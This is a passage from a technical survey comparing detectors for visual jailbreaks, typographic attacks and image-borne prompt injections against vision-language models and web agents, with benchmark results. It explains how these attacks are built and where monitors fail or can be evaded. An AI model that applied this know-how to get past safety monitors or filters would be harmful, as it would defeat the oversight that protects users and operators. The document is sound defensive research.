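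A linear classifier trained on the same task reached an AUC of 100%, but it had learned what the artificially added text looked like and treated many photos with real-world writing as text-free. The writing in those photos was harmless, but an attacker might evade the classifier by writing the false label by hand.

The November paper has something closer to an alarm, a gate that decides for each image whether to suppress a head. It measures the size of the head's contribution to the CLS token, φ, and suppresses the head only if

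(φ − μ) / σ > θ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of φ on text-free images. On the largest CLIP model, the gate cut the loss on clean photos from 3.3 points to 0.4 and kept most of the protection. Liu and colleagues judge it by its effect on accuracy, though, and a good gate can be a terrible alarm. For the three VLM encoders, the best threshold they tried was θ = 0.25. If φ followed a bell curve, a head would exceed that threshold on about 40% of text-free images. Suppressing a text head on a photo of a dog does little harm, but an alarm on 40% of such photos would be useless.

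The meaning of the text doesn't seem to affect these heads much, either. When Liu and colleagues replaced real words with scrambled letter shapes, the ranking of heads in a small CLIP model stayed almost the same, with a correlation of 0.98. In the VLM encoders, the images that most strongly activated the text features included signs, advertisements, menus and product labels.

Three examples show what a detector would have to distinguish:

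- A street sign says "no left turn". A self-driving car needs to read it. SCAM uses the same phrase as an attack, on a sticky note beside an unrelated object.
- An apple has a note on it that says "pear". This is a standard typographic attack if the system has to name the fruit. If the user asks what the note says, "pear" is the right answer.
- A scanned invoice is almost entirely text. Ignoring the text would leave nothing to answer questions about.

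A text detector flags all three images. No threshold on the amount of text would help, because the invoice has the most writing and the apple has the least.

### Would a mismatch between word and object work better?

The clue in the apple photo is that the written word doesn't match the fruit. *Dyslexify*'s probes suggest that an encoder monitor could detect this mismatch, since one probe can identify the object and another the written word from the same vector. A detector could run both and raise an alarm when the answers differ. This is an inference from the probe results, as none of the four suppression papers tests such a detector or gives a recall or false positive rate for separating typographic attacks from harmless text.

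The mismatch rule would flag the apple but accept one labelled "apple", which already makes it better than a text detector. It might also flag the other two examples, because the words "no left turn" don't describe a metal sign on a pole, and an invoice for 12 office chairs shows a sheet of paper and no chairs. Brand names would cause false alarms too, since a car with "Jaguar" on the back is not an attack, and neither is a petrol station called Shell.

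A developer could make exceptions for signs, documents and packaging, but attackers could then put their words on those objects. The exceptions would work best where the range of images is narrow. For example, on a factory line that sorts fruit, almost any written word other than the name of the fruit would be suspicious.

The probes are also limited to a fixed list of 100 classes, and the word probe outputs one of them even if the image contains no text. A practical version would first check for writing and then handle any word, including misspellings, names and other languages.

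Subtle mismatches between word and image may be the most dangerous. Wang and colleagues attacked CLIP with 579 one-word labels and found that attacks succeeded more often when the word was already similar to the image in CLIP's embedding space. Choosing words this way raised the success rate by 21% over random choice. "Pear" is therefore likely to be a better attack on an apple than "lorry", and harder to catch with a detector that measures how different the word and the object are. A threshold low enough to catch "pear" would also flag many harmless captions that describe a photo loosely.

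SCAM's pairs of attacked and clean photos could provide part of a test. But the notes in the clean photos are blank, so even a detector that only recognises text could get an excellent score. A fair test would also need photos with harmless writing, including correct labels, shop signs, packaging and documents. The false positive rate on those photos would show whether the detector recognises attacks or only text.

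### Embedding distance and attack success

Another possible signal is how closely an image of text matches the text itself in a shared embedding space. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) rendered 1,000 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers as images of black text on a white background, using 12 font sizes from 6 to 28 pixels. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral-Large-3 and a small Qwen3-VL. These images are written jailbreaks, so the text doesn't mislabel anything.

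For each prompt p and its picture I, they calculated

d(p, I) = ‖ image embedding of I − text embedding of p ‖

after scaling both embeddings to length 1. Two separate embedding models supplied the vectors, so the method needs no access to the VLM under attack.

As the font grew, the distance fell and the attacks succeeded more often. Across the four VLMs, the correlation between average distance and success rate was between −0.71 and −0.80 with the embedding model JinaCLIP, and between −0.81 and −0.93 with Qwen3-VL-Embedding. Blurring or rotating the images gave a similar pattern, with correlations of −0.72 to −0.89 for JinaCLIP.

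Each font-size correlation has only 12 data points, one for each size, and each point is an average over the whole set of prompts. The correlations show that sizes with a lower average distance have a higher success rate, but not that distance can predict which individual images will succeed. Within a single font size, JinaCLIP's distances had a standard deviation of about 0.03 to 0.05, while the average changed by only 0.065 between 12 and 28 pixels, so the distances for individual images of different sizes must overlap heavily.

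Most of the correlation also comes from the two smallest fonts, which the VLMs struggled to read. The published averages make this easy to check for JinaCLIP:

| VLM | All 12 sizes | Without 6 and 8 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.80 | +0.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.73 | +0.80 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | −0.71 | −0.13 |
| Qwen3-VL | −0.80 | −0.57 |

When the text is large enough to read, the relationship nearly disappears for two of the models and reverses for Claude. Ten data points are too few to take the reversal seriously, but they suggest that the distance mainly measures whether the text is legible.

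The pattern also doesn't hold across types of attack. Prompts from the GPTFuzz method had the lowest average distance, 1.07, but never worked on GPT-4o as images. Prompts from the TAP method had a higher distance, 1.12, and worked 38% of the time.

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested only attack images, so the false positive rate of a detector based on this distance can't be calculated from their data. A clearly printed recipe would presumably also lie close to its own text, and the distance wouldn't distinguish it from a clearly printed jailbreak. The defender also doesn't have the attacker's original prompt. The system would have to transcribe the image before calculating the distance, and it could then check the transcribed words directly.

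## Can the encoder reveal a visual jailbreak, or does the evidence appear only in the language model?

Balakrishnan and colleagues put the whole harmful request in the image. Many other visual jailbreaks put part or all of it in the user's typed prompt, which the encoder doesn't receive. An encoder monitor's ability to detect a jailbreak therefore depends on where the attacker puts the request. Monitors that read the language model's hidden states are a natural comparison because they also have access to the prompt.

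### Where the harmful request is

In a perturbation jailbreak, the attacker types the harmful request openly and adds to an image noise optimised to stop the model from refusing.

Some jailbreak images instead display the request as text. FigStep images, for example, show a title such as "Methods to [do something illegal]" followed by an empty numbered list. The typed prompt only asks the model to fill in the list.

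When a request is split between an image and text, each part can look harmless on its own. *HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a picture of a weapon with the question "How to assemble this?" The same picture would be fine with the question "Which museum has one of these?"

An encoder monitor has to give a picture the same score whether the question that comes with it is harmful or harmless. If a test pairs each of 100 pictures with one question of each kind, the attacks and the clean inputs have identical sets of scores. The AUC is then exactly 50%, regardless of which layer the monitor reads or how much training data it has.

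An encoder monitor is more promising for harmful requests displayed as text in the image, because encoders represent written words well. But whether the user means harm still depends on context, since a moderator might upload a FigStep image to ask which policy it breaks.

For perturbation jailbreaks, any evidence in the image itself must already be in the encoder's vectors. The language model combines these vectors with the prompt, and its further processing may make the evidence easier for a simple detector to find.

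### One direction for perturbed images

NEARSIDE, an early hidden-state monitor, looks for perturbation jailbreaks. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Effective and Efficient Adversarial Detection for Vision-Language Models via a Single Vector*, collected pairs of inputs with the same query, one with a clean image and one with a perturbed image. For each input they recorded e, the activation of the language model's last layer at the final input token. This token can draw on the whole image and prompt. They then averaged the differences:

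d = average of (e for the attacked input − e for the clean input)

The result is the "attacking direction". A new input's score shows how far its activation extends in that direction:

score = (e · d) / ‖d‖

If d is (3, 4), which has length 5, an activation of (2, 1) scores (6 + 4)/5 = 2. The threshold is halfway between the average scores of attacked and clean inputs in the training data. If those averages were 6 and 1, the threshold would be 3.5, so NEARSIDE would let this input through.

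The team built the RADAR dataset from COCO photos, with 4,000 samples split between two VLMs, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. Each VLM has 500 training samples and three test sets of 500. HH-RLHF and Harm-Data contain harmful requests and answers, and D-corpus contains derogatory sentences. Every sample has one clean and one attacked input, so we can calculate the false positive rate (FPR) from the published accuracy and recall. The table gives recall, then FPR.

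| Test set | LLaVA | MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 78.2%, 9.4% | 99.6%, 0.8% |
| D-corpus | 88.4%, 0.4% | 63.2%, 1.0% |
| Harm-Data | 43.0%, 1.0% | 100%, 0% |

A single direction can detect attacks extremely well, but the results are erratic. On Harm-Data, NEARSIDE caught every attack on MiniGPT-4 but fewer than half of those on LLaVA. The LLaVA scores separated attacks from benign inputs fairly well, but the threshold set on the training data did not suit the test data. Huang and colleagues report that a different threshold would have raised recall to 87.6%, but they could only have found it by using the test data. It would also have raised the FPR to about 7%, calculated from their F1 score.

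Average accuracy was 83.1% on LLaVA and 93.5% on MiniGPT-4. JailGuard, which compares a VLM's answers to altered copies of an image, averaged 52% and 55%, barely better than guessing.

RADAR has a big advantage over most jailbreak tests because its clean and attacked inputs share a query, so a detector can't succeed by recognising the prompt. But Huang and colleagues didn't test an encoder monitor on the same images, so their results don't show whether the language model's activations were needed for detection.

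### Signs of a refusal

NEARSIDE needs attacked images to find its direction. HiddenDetect instead looks for signs of a refusal, on the premise that a model with safety training starts to represent a refusal internally before it writes anything.

Jiang and colleagues collected words that models use in refusals and warnings. Their published list has 20 entries, including "sorry", "illegal" and "dangerous". At each layer, they used the model's own output matrix to convert the final token's activation into a score for every word in the vocabulary. If z is this list of scores, the layer's refusal strength is

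F = (sum of the refusal words' scores) / (√20 × ‖z‖)

F is the cosine similarity between z and a vector with 1 for every refusal word and 0 for every other word. HiddenDetect adds up F across a range of layers and flags the input if the total is high.

A dozen example prompts, half of them unsafe, are enough to choose the range of layers. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6, the range is layers 16 to 29. In one test on FigStep images, the AUC was 83.0% with the chosen layers, 64.0% with all layers, and 50.2%, no better than chance, without the chosen layers.

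Plainly harmful requests produced a strong refusal signal in the model. Jailbreaks produced a weaker signal that peaked in a later layer, and adding a generated image delayed the peak further. Attacks were more likely to succeed when the signal peaked late.

Jiang and colleagues took their clean inputs from MM-Vet, a set of ordinary questions about images. On MM-SafetyBench, a collection of image-based jailbreaks, HiddenDetect's AUC was 99.7% with LLaVA, 99.1% with CogVLM and 91.0% with Qwen-VL. It did worse on FigStep images, with AUCs of 84.6%, 82.3% and 76.4% for the same three models. GradSafe, the best baseline in the main comparison, examines the model's gradients. With LLaVA, it scored 88.9% on MM-SafetyBench and 76.0% on FigStep.

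Other researchers have had less success with HiddenDetect. Nian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *JailDAM*, also used the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6 and clean inputs from MM-Vet, but measured AUCs of 82.7% on MM-SafetyBench and 57.7% on FigStep. The reason for the large gap is unclear.

### Training without attack examples

A detector trained on known attacks may fail on new ones. In *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) therefore trained their detector on ordinary harmful requests and safe questions, without any jailbreaks.

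The first part of the detector is a set of linear classifiers, one for each layer of the language model. Each one estimates the probability that an input is unsafe from the activation at the final token:

p = sigmoid(w · e + b)

The team trained these classifiers on 100 pairs of safe and unsafe inputs, with images generated to match the text. They kept only the layers where accuracy on separate validation data reached 90%.

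The second part is an autoencoder, a small network that compresses the list of probabilities and tries to rebuild it. It trains only on safe inputs, so it should rebuild unfamiliar patterns badly. The detector flags an input if the squared error is above a threshold. In a made-up example with three layers, the probabilities are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.3, and the autoencoder returns 0.2 for each. The error is 0.04 + 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.30, which is above the 0.253 threshold that Liang and colleagues set for LLaVA.

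The detector works better when it uses all the layers together. At a typical layer, the probability ranges for safe and attacked inputs overlap by more than 40%. When the team replaced the autoencoder with a separate threshold for each layer, average AUC fell from about 97–98% to 86–88%.

The main tests used six attacks and 400 clean inputs from MM-Vet2, a successor to MM-Vet. Four attacks manipulate the prompt or the content of the image. For example, FC-Attack uses flowcharts, while MML disguises the request in the image and explains in the prompt how to decode it. The other two, VAJM and UMK, use perturbations. The table gives AUC in percent for LLaVA-1.6, Qwen2.5-VL and CogVLM, in that order.

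| Attack | Learning to Detect | HiddenDetect |
|---|---|---|
| FC-Attack | 99.0, 100.0, 99.0 | 91.0, 60.3, 86.1 |
| JOOD | 96.7, 98.9, 96.8 | 90.7, 93.5, 75.8 |
| HADES | 99.9, 99.9, 99.8 | 98.9, 96.3, 89.7 |
| MML | 96.5, 92.5, 88.0 | 32.7, 57.0, 69.5 |
| VAJM | 99.6, 100.0, 99.4 | 96.8, 85.7, 88.8 |
| UMK | 97.6, 98.9, 99.2 | 83.7, 72.0, 87.3 |

Learning to Detect does well on both perturbations and manipulated content, so the language model's activations contain usable evidence of both. MML is the hardest attack for it on all three models. GradSafe does better on MML, with AUCs of 98% to 100%, but its AUC on UMK with LLaVA is only 3%, meaning it ranks almost every attack as safer than the clean inputs.

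Liang and colleagues' classifiers were more than 90% accurate from the fourth layer on. They separate ordinary harmful requests from questions such as whether a vehicle is tall and large, and the wording alone may be enough for that. Jiang and colleagues measured the refusal signal instead, and found that images delay it. The two findings are compatible, because a model could represent the subject of a request early and begin to represent a refusal much later.

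The choice of clean inputs also strongly affects the results. In an earlier version of the same work, *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) took five of the attacks and tested detectors on them with clean images from each of two sources. Their detector's average AUC was 99.99% on all three models with SEED-Bench images and between 96.8% and 98.2% with MM-Vet2 images. Switching from SEED-Bench to MM-Vet2 lowered HiddenDetect's average from 94.1% to 82.0% on CogVLM but raised it from 67.6% to 81.6% on Qwen2.5-VL.

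In *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, Hua, Li and colleagues warn that detectors that learn only what safe inputs look like tend to mistake unfamiliar harmless inputs for malicious ones. Even on familiar inputs, Liang and colleagues' detector would raise many false alarms, because they set its threshold at the value that 10% of held-out clean inputs exceed.

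### One detector, three host models

A hidden-state monitor depends on its host model, the model whose activations it reads. In *SALLIE*, Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) use the same method with several small VLMs and show how much the host can matter.

SALLIE compares an input with a library of about 45,000 harmless and 20,000 malicious examples. At each layer, it finds the k examples whose final-token activations are most similar to the input's and calculates the share that are malicious. It averages these shares over a range of layers and flags the input if the average reaches a threshold. For example, with 11 neighbours at each of 8 layers, an input scores 0.25 if 22 of its 88 neighbours are malicious.

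The image tests contain 200 FigStep jailbreaks, 446 visual prompt injections and 460 clean images. Azov and colleagues tuned the number of neighbours, the layers and the threshold separately for each host model.

| Host model | Jailbreaks missed | Prompt injections missed | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Gemma-3 | 24% | 32% | 0% |
| SmolVLM2 | 100% | 59% | 0% |

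SALLIE catches every FigStep image with one host model and none with another, partly because its thresholds differ. It flags an image if at least about 5 of 88 comparisons are with malicious examples when the host is Phi-3.5, but needs about 178 of 187 when the host is Gemma-3.

The team chose each threshold to flag at most 0.1% of clean validation images, but with Phi-3.5 the detector flagged about 50 of the 460 clean test images. This doesn't seem to be a basic limitation of Phi-3.5, because the detector raised no false alarms with it in another test. There, the team chose the neighbour and layer settings jointly on Phi-3.5 and Gemma-3, and tuned only the threshold for each host. The F1 with Phi-3.5 was 99%, which implies a recall of about 98%. With the same settings, tuning the threshold raised the F1 from 68% to 98% on Gemma-4 E2B, which the team hadn't used to choose the settings.

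Detection with SmolVLM2 remained poor however the team tuned it, with an F1 on images between 37% and 44%. Hua and colleagues' detector, which also uses nearest neighbours, had the same difficulty in Azov and colleagues' tests, where it missed 71% of the FigStep images with SmolVLM2 but 1% with Phi-3.5. SmolVLM2 may represent these attacks less clearly. Phi-3.5 has had more safety training, which could help, but the two models also differ in size, design and training data.

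An average across benchmarks can also obscure a complete failure on one of them. With Gemma-3, SALLIE missed only 1% of the injections from VPI-Bench but all 140 from Astra.

HiddenDetect missed every FigStep image in this comparison and 91% of the prompt injections, though it raised no false alarms on clean images. Its threshold had to meet the same 0.1% limit on false alarms in the validation data. Under a limit this strict, a detector can have a respectable AUC and still miss every attack.

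### Attempts that would have failed

An attack can change the encoder's output without changing the answer. Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Corrupted but Correct*, using 200 COCO photos and the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL. They changed each pixel by up to 16/255 to make the model output "A coconut.", optimising the perturbation against the encoder alone and then against the whole model.

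The team divided the photos into three groups. For 38 photos, the encoder attack reached a low loss and the target word appeared in the model's description. For 9, the loss was low but the word did not appear. The other 153 had a higher loss at the encoder stage, and the paper calls them resistant.

To follow the attack through the model, the team converted activations into scores for all 152,064 words and word pieces in the vocabulary and recorded the rank of the piece for "coconut". The table shows how much the attack changed that piece's average rank. A negative number means the attack moved it closer to the top, as the attacker intended.

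| Group | Projection layer output | Last language-model layer |
|---|---|---|
| Word appeared (38 photos) | −5,724 | −3,754 |
| Low loss, no word (9 photos) | −2,274 | −3,232 |
| Resistant (50 of the 153 photos) | −3,619 | +1,580 |

In the resistant photos, the attack moved the encoder's output toward "coconut", but by the last layer the language model was further from that word than with the clean photos. The direction reversed around layers 15 to 18 of 28. Arokiaraj and colleagues conclude that the language model amplifies the corrupted signal in susceptible photos and suppresses it in resistant ones.

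The evidence is stronger for suppression than for amplification. In the susceptible group, the shift is smaller at the last layer than at the projection layer, so "preserved" would describe it better than "amplified", although ranks from different layers aren't strictly comparable.

The grouping is also a problem because it defines resistant photos by their high encoder loss, which means the encoder attack had worked less well on them from the start. The 9 photos in the middle group are the clearest cases of an attack that worked on the encoder but failed to change the answer, and they show no suppression at the last layer.

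With the word "A" already in place, the rank of "coconut" was exactly 3,488 for all 200 photos, clean and attacked. This looks suspicious because 200 different photos should cause at least some variation. The image may not have affected that calculation, though Arokiaraj and colleagues treat the constant rank as a fixed property of the model. The study also covers only one model and one harmless target phrase, and includes no jailbreaks.

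The basic point still holds for jailbreaks, since VLMs refuse many of them without a detector. Nian and colleagues measured how often four undefended VLMs refused them.

| VLM | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep | JailBreakV-28K |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 28% | 52% | 51% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 27% | 46% | 54% |
| CogVLM | 14% | 18% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 48% | 64% | 83% |

If an encoder monitor flagged every FigStep image sent to the smaller LLaVA, about half of its alarms would be for attempts the model would have refused. The encoder's output isn't enough to identify those attempts, because refusal also depends on the prompt and the language model.

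These alarms on failed attempts are useful to an operator who wants to find attackers, because the same person can try again with another prompt or model. If the operator only wants to prevent harmful answers, there is no benefit in blocking an input that the model would have refused. Blocking may also affect an innocent user who asks an ordinary question about an image that someone else perturbed.

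Hidden-state monitors don't necessarily detect whether a jailbreak succeeded either. HiddenDetect measures a refusal signal, which successful jailbreaks tend to weaken, so it may work best on attempts that would have failed anyway. This is a guess, because the published AUCs don't separate successful attempts from failed ones.

The difference between attempted and successful attacks also affects comparisons between detectors. Huang and colleagues kept only samples where the clean image led to a harmless answer and the attacked image led to a harmful one, so NEARSIDE's recall is the share of successful attacks it detects. Azov and colleagues count every FigStep image as an attack, whatever the host model would have answered, so SALLIE's recall covers all attempts.

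### Comparing the encoder with the language model

The most informative experiment would train the same detector on every layer of the encoder and the language model, using the same jailbreaks, but no such comparison appears to have been published as of December 2026. SAEgis compares layers only up to the projection layer, and only on perturbations. HiddenDetect, Learning to Detect and SALLIE compare layers only within the language model.

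JailDAM comes closest to detecting jailbreaks from the encoder alone. It embeds the image and the prompt with CLIP's image and text encoders and doesn't use the VLM's activations. GPT-4o first turns safety policies into short descriptions of unsafe concepts, 40 for each category of harm. JailDAM measures how similar the image and the prompt are to each concept. An autoencoder trained on safe inputs then tries to reconstruct these similarities, and a large error suggests an attack. JailDAM also updates its list of concepts as new inputs arrive.

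Nian and colleagues compared it with detectors that use the language model's activations or gradients, again with MM-Vet as the clean data. The table gives AUC in percent.

| Detector | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep | JailBreakV-28K |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailDAM | 94.7 | 96.1 | 94.7 |
| HiddenDetect, 7B host | 82.7 | 57.7 | 83.3 |
| HiddenDetect, 13B host | 83.0 | 86.2 | 86.3 |
| GradSafe, 7B host | 85.1 | 68.0 | 90.8 |

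CLIP embeddings can therefore be enough to separate these jailbreaks from these clean inputs. The size of JailDAM's lead is less certain, because in a separate test of the updates its AUC on JailBreakV-28K was 87.3%, not 94.7%. Without the updates it was 85.3%, about the same as HiddenDetect's.

JailDAM uses the text prompt as well as the image. Nian and colleagues don't report results for the image alone, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the evidence was in the image embedding.

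The text prompt alone may reveal a lot about whether an input is a jailbreak. In Azov and colleagues' tests, a text-only detector called EEG-Defender caught all 200 FigStep jailbreaks. It also flagged 53% of the clean inputs, far too many for practical use, but it still did better than chance. FigStep's typed prompts follow a template that ordinary users rarely need, so any detector that reads the prompt could learn to recognise the template instead of the harmful request in the image.

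Without a direct comparison of encoder and language-model monitors, the conclusions differ by type of jailbreak. SAEgis shows that an encoder monitor can find traces of adversarial perturbations in at least one VLM, but it is unknown whether such a monitor would beat NEARSIDE or Learning to Detect on the same images. An encoder monitor might also detect requests displayed in the image, but its detection rate is unknown. It can't detect a request split between the image and the question when the same image would be harmless with another question.

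A good test would pair each image with both a harmful and a harmless prompt, and each prompt with both an attack image and a clean one. The clean images would include harmless numbered lists in the style of FigStep. For text, Jiang and colleagues added 150 harmless questions in FigStep's step-by-step format to their clean data, but their image tests have no similar control.

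## How do encoder monitors compare with filters that inspect the image?

Input filters need no access to the VLM's internals. Some take a fraction of a second per image and others more than a minute, and no single kind suits every attack.

### How the main filters work

The obvious filter for written attacks transcribes the text in an image, then uses a text classifier to check the transcript for hostile instructions. This suits jailbreaks and prompt injections written in the image, and many text classifiers of this kind already exist. It does little against typographic attacks. If a note on an apple reads "pear", the transcript is just that word, which contains no hostile instruction. The filter is also little use against adversarial perturbations, which usually add no text to transcribe.

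Transcription can also be slow, depending on the text reader. In *SnapGuard*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran DeepSeek-OCR on screenshots of attacked web pages, which took an average of 78.69 seconds per image. They then gave the transcripts to five text detectors. The best of these, PromptArmor, caught 29% of attacks, averaged over eight sets of attack images. Tesseract, a simpler text reader, processed each screenshot twice in under two seconds on an ordinary CPU.

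Cleaning filters compress, blur or rebuild the image to destroy any perturbation. Diffusion-based cleaning adds random noise and uses an image generator to remove it, ideally along with the attacker's noise. The VLM receives the cleaned image, so cleaning can protect it without detecting an attack. For detection, a developer can compare the VLM's captions before and after cleaning and flag large changes. Light cleaning leaves words readable, so it won't stop typographic attacks such as a sticky note or a hostile banner, and cleaning strong enough to erase the words would also make documents unreadable.

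Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *JailGuard*, compare the VLM's answers to several altered copies of an image. They argue that attacks are more fragile than ordinary inputs, so small alterations will break the attack in some copies and the answers will diverge. JailGuard makes up to eight copies, using changes such as rotation, cropping, masking and blur. It turns each answer into a vector and calculates the cosine similarity between every pair of answers. For each answer i, it then divides the similarities by their total to get a list of shares, Qᵢ. The difference between two answers is

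D(i, j) = Σₖ Qᵢ(k) ln( Qᵢ(k) / Qⱼ(k) )

JailGuard flags the image if any of these differences reaches a threshold, which is 0.025 for images on the VLM MiniGPT-4. If there are only two copies and their answers have a similarity of 0.9, the shares are 0.526 and 0.474 for one answer and the reverse for the other, so the difference D is about 0.006. At a similarity of 0.7, D is about 0.063 and JailGuard flags the image. JailGuard has a separate rule for when the VLM refuses every copy, because the refusals would all look alike.

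JailGuard's developers measured its accuracy on images at 82.9%, in tests that included only attacks that had succeeded against the VLM. They warn that its settings depend on the model and that it may miss unfamiliar attacks. In a later test by Huang and colleagues, JailGuard barely beat guessing on perturbation jailbreaks, which supports that warning. Large written instructions are also a problem for JailGuard because they can survive mild alterations and produce the same answer every time.

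*MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu et al., 2024) uses an image generator to turn the VLM's caption back into a picture. If a perturbation makes the VLM describe a tank as an ambulance, the new picture will show an ambulance. MirrorCheck embeds both pictures with one or more image encoders, mostly versions of CLIP, and flags the original if the average similarity is too low. In one test with the captioning model BLIP, the similarity averaged 0.71 for clean images and 0.48 for attacked ones. With MiniGPT-4 the averages were 0.65 and 0.57, which leaves a much smaller gap in which to set a threshold.

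MirrorCheck checks for wrong descriptions, so it is poorly suited to detecting prompt injection. A VLM can describe a web page correctly and still follow the instruction on it. Typographic attacks may also get past the comparison, because CLIP might place a clock labelled "taxi" close to a picture of a taxi.

The last option is a guard model, a separate VLM that classifies the image as an attack or not. A developer can prompt an existing model or train a small one. A guard model can use both the meaning of the text and its position in the image, so it is best suited to written attacks. The choice of guard model matters a great deal, just as SALLIE's results depended heavily on its host model.

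### Filters against perturbations

Fares and colleagues tested several filters on equal numbers of clean and perturbed images, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives accuracy in percent. AttackVLM-T computes the perturbation on another model, and AttackVLM-Q also queries the target model. Feature squeezing compares captions before and after simple cleaning, DiffPure cleans images with a diffusion model, and CIDER measures how diffusion-based cleaning changes the match between image and text.

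| Target and attack | Feature squeezing | DiffPure | CIDER | JailGuard | MirrorCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2, AttackVLM-T | 61 | 80 | 84 | 82 | 94 |
| BLIP-2, AttackVLM-Q | 61 | 83 | 77 | 80 | 99 |
| LLaVA, Attack-MMFM | – | 67 | 83 | 85 | 85 |
| MiniGPT-4, AttackVLM-T | 54 | 62 | 85 | 85 | 67 |

MirrorCheck is clearly the best on BLIP-2, but it ties with JailGuard on LLaVA and is 18 points behind on MiniGPT-4. Its threshold is set where recall exceeds the false positive rate by the widest margin, which gives missed attacks and false alarms equal weight. A service that is rarely attacked would need a stricter threshold and would miss more attacks.

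A simpler check that compares the image directly with the VLM's answer in CLIP's embedding space was only 51% to 62% accurate. Fares and colleagues suspect that models like CLIP treat a sentence too much like an unordered list of words. A perturbation that moves the image's embedding toward the false description would also defeat this check.

GeoDetect had an AUC above 96% for attacks on a convolutional CLIP's image encoder, but it can't be ranked against these results because it wasn't included in the comparison, and the attacks, images and measures all differ.

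### A direct comparison on web pages

*WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares an encoder-based detector with input filters on the same images. The benchmark contains 2,022 malicious and 948 clean images, mostly screenshots of the kind web agents use.

The encoder-based detector, Embedding-I, uses logistic regression on the final image embedding of a small CLIP model, ViT-B/32, to classify whether an image is malicious. It runs its own copy of CLIP rather than using the agent's encoder. Liu and colleagues trained it on 1,000 clean photos from COCO and 1,000 malicious images from the JailGuard project, so its training data included no attacks on web agents.

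The table gives recall for each attack and, in the last two rows, the false positive rate. All figures are percentages. The fine-tuned LLaVA was trained on the same images as Embedding-I.

| Images | Embedding-I | JailGuard | Fine-tuned LLaVA | Prompted GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VWA-Adv: perturbed product image | 8.7 | 13.1 | 9.4 | 3.0 |
| VWA-Adv: screenshot with that image | 0 | 3.5 | 8.5 | 0 |
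| WebInject: perturbed web page | 2.2 | 5.4 | 6.0 | 0 |
| EIA: faint form element with instructions | 0 | 5.7 | 30.2 | 77.6 |
| Pop-up | 0 | 8.3 | 57.9 | 75.5 |
| WASP: hostile forum posts | 0 | 3.6 | 57.1 | 92.9 |
| VPI: pop-ups, emails and messages | 14.5 | 8.3 | 11.0 | 93.8 |
| Clean single images (FPR) | 0.9 | 3.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Clean screenshots (FPR) | 0.1 | 5.0 | 12.0 | 0.3 |

GPT-4o, a 2024 model, is far ahead on visible attacks but nearly useless against perturbations. LLaVA-1.5 detected no attacks with the same prompt.

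Screenshots can reveal malicious pop-ups that text detectors miss. GPT-4o caught about 75% of the pop-ups from screenshots, while the best text detector caught 0.9% of their text segments and all five text detectors together caught 1.4%. The text can be as bland as a request to click a numbered button. Liu and colleagues think the image detectors benefit from the obvious change to the page's layout. If so, ordinary cookie notices and sign-up boxes could cause false alarms. The benchmark has no matched set of harmless pop-ups to test this.

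JailGuard did badly even on perturbations, but the test may have been unfair. In the test, MiniGPT-4 described each image, but the attacks had targeted other models. If an attack has no effect on MiniGPT-4, JailGuard may have nothing to detect.

Embedding-I used a strict threshold, but its AUC was only 60.5%, so a looser threshold wouldn't have helped much. Training it on web attacks improved detection of the attack used in training, but the improvement transferred unevenly to other attacks. A version trained on EIA caught more of the WASP and VPI attacks but flagged 10.8% of clean screenshots, and a version trained on VWA-Adv screenshots flagged 20.2% of them.

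These results are bad for this detector, but they are weaker evidence against encoder monitors in general. ViT-B/32 takes images of 224 by 224 pixels. When a page 1,280 pixels wide is shrunk to that size, letters 16 pixels high become less than 3 pixels high, so the words of an injection are probably illegible before the image reaches CLIP. Embedding-I also uses one vector for the whole page, and SAEgis found that the most transferable traces of perturbations were in the encoder's first layer.

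### SnapGuard's simpler checks

Du and colleagues wanted a filter that could run without a GPU, so they built SnapGuard, which combines a measure of visual texture with a search for suspicious phrases.

For texture, it calculates how sharply the brightness changes at each pixel, g, and takes the variance over the whole image:

φ = average of g² − (average of g)²

SnapGuard treats low variance in pixel changes as suspicious because Du and colleagues found that injected pages tend to be unusually smooth. For example, four pixels with changes of 0, 10, 20 and 30 have a variance of 350 − 225 = 125, while changes of 14, 15, 15 and 16 have a variance of 0.5. Two clean examples scored about 17,000, while two malicious ones scored 457 and 2,672. The threshold of 4,450 allows 5% false alarms from this check alone.

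SnapGuard's phrase search uses Tesseract to read the screenshot twice, first as it is and then with the white and nearly white pixels inverted. Suppose an attacker writes in very pale grey (brightness 235) on a white background (255). The contrast is only 20, so Tesseract may miss the words. Inversion turns the background black and leaves the grey text unchanged, raising the contrast to 235. SnapGuard then looks for requests to click something, enter a password, follow a link or ignore earlier instructions.

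SnapGuard had an average recall of 66% and an average F1 of 75% across the eight sets of attack images, compared with 55% and 71% for GPT-4o. SnapGuard caught 53% of WebInject's perturbed pages and 75% of VWA-Adv's perturbed product images, while GPT-4o caught 0% and 4%. But SnapGuard caught only 13% of the screenshots that contained those product images.

GPT-4o's average recall in WAInjectBench was 38%, which differs from Du and colleagues' figure mostly because the two averages were calculated differently. Du and colleagues gave each set equal weight, while more than half of WAInjectBench's malicious images are perturbations, which GPT-4o almost never catches.

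SnapGuard's main weakness is that it flags 14% of clean screenshots. A plain login page could easily look suspicious both because it has little texture and because it has a password field.

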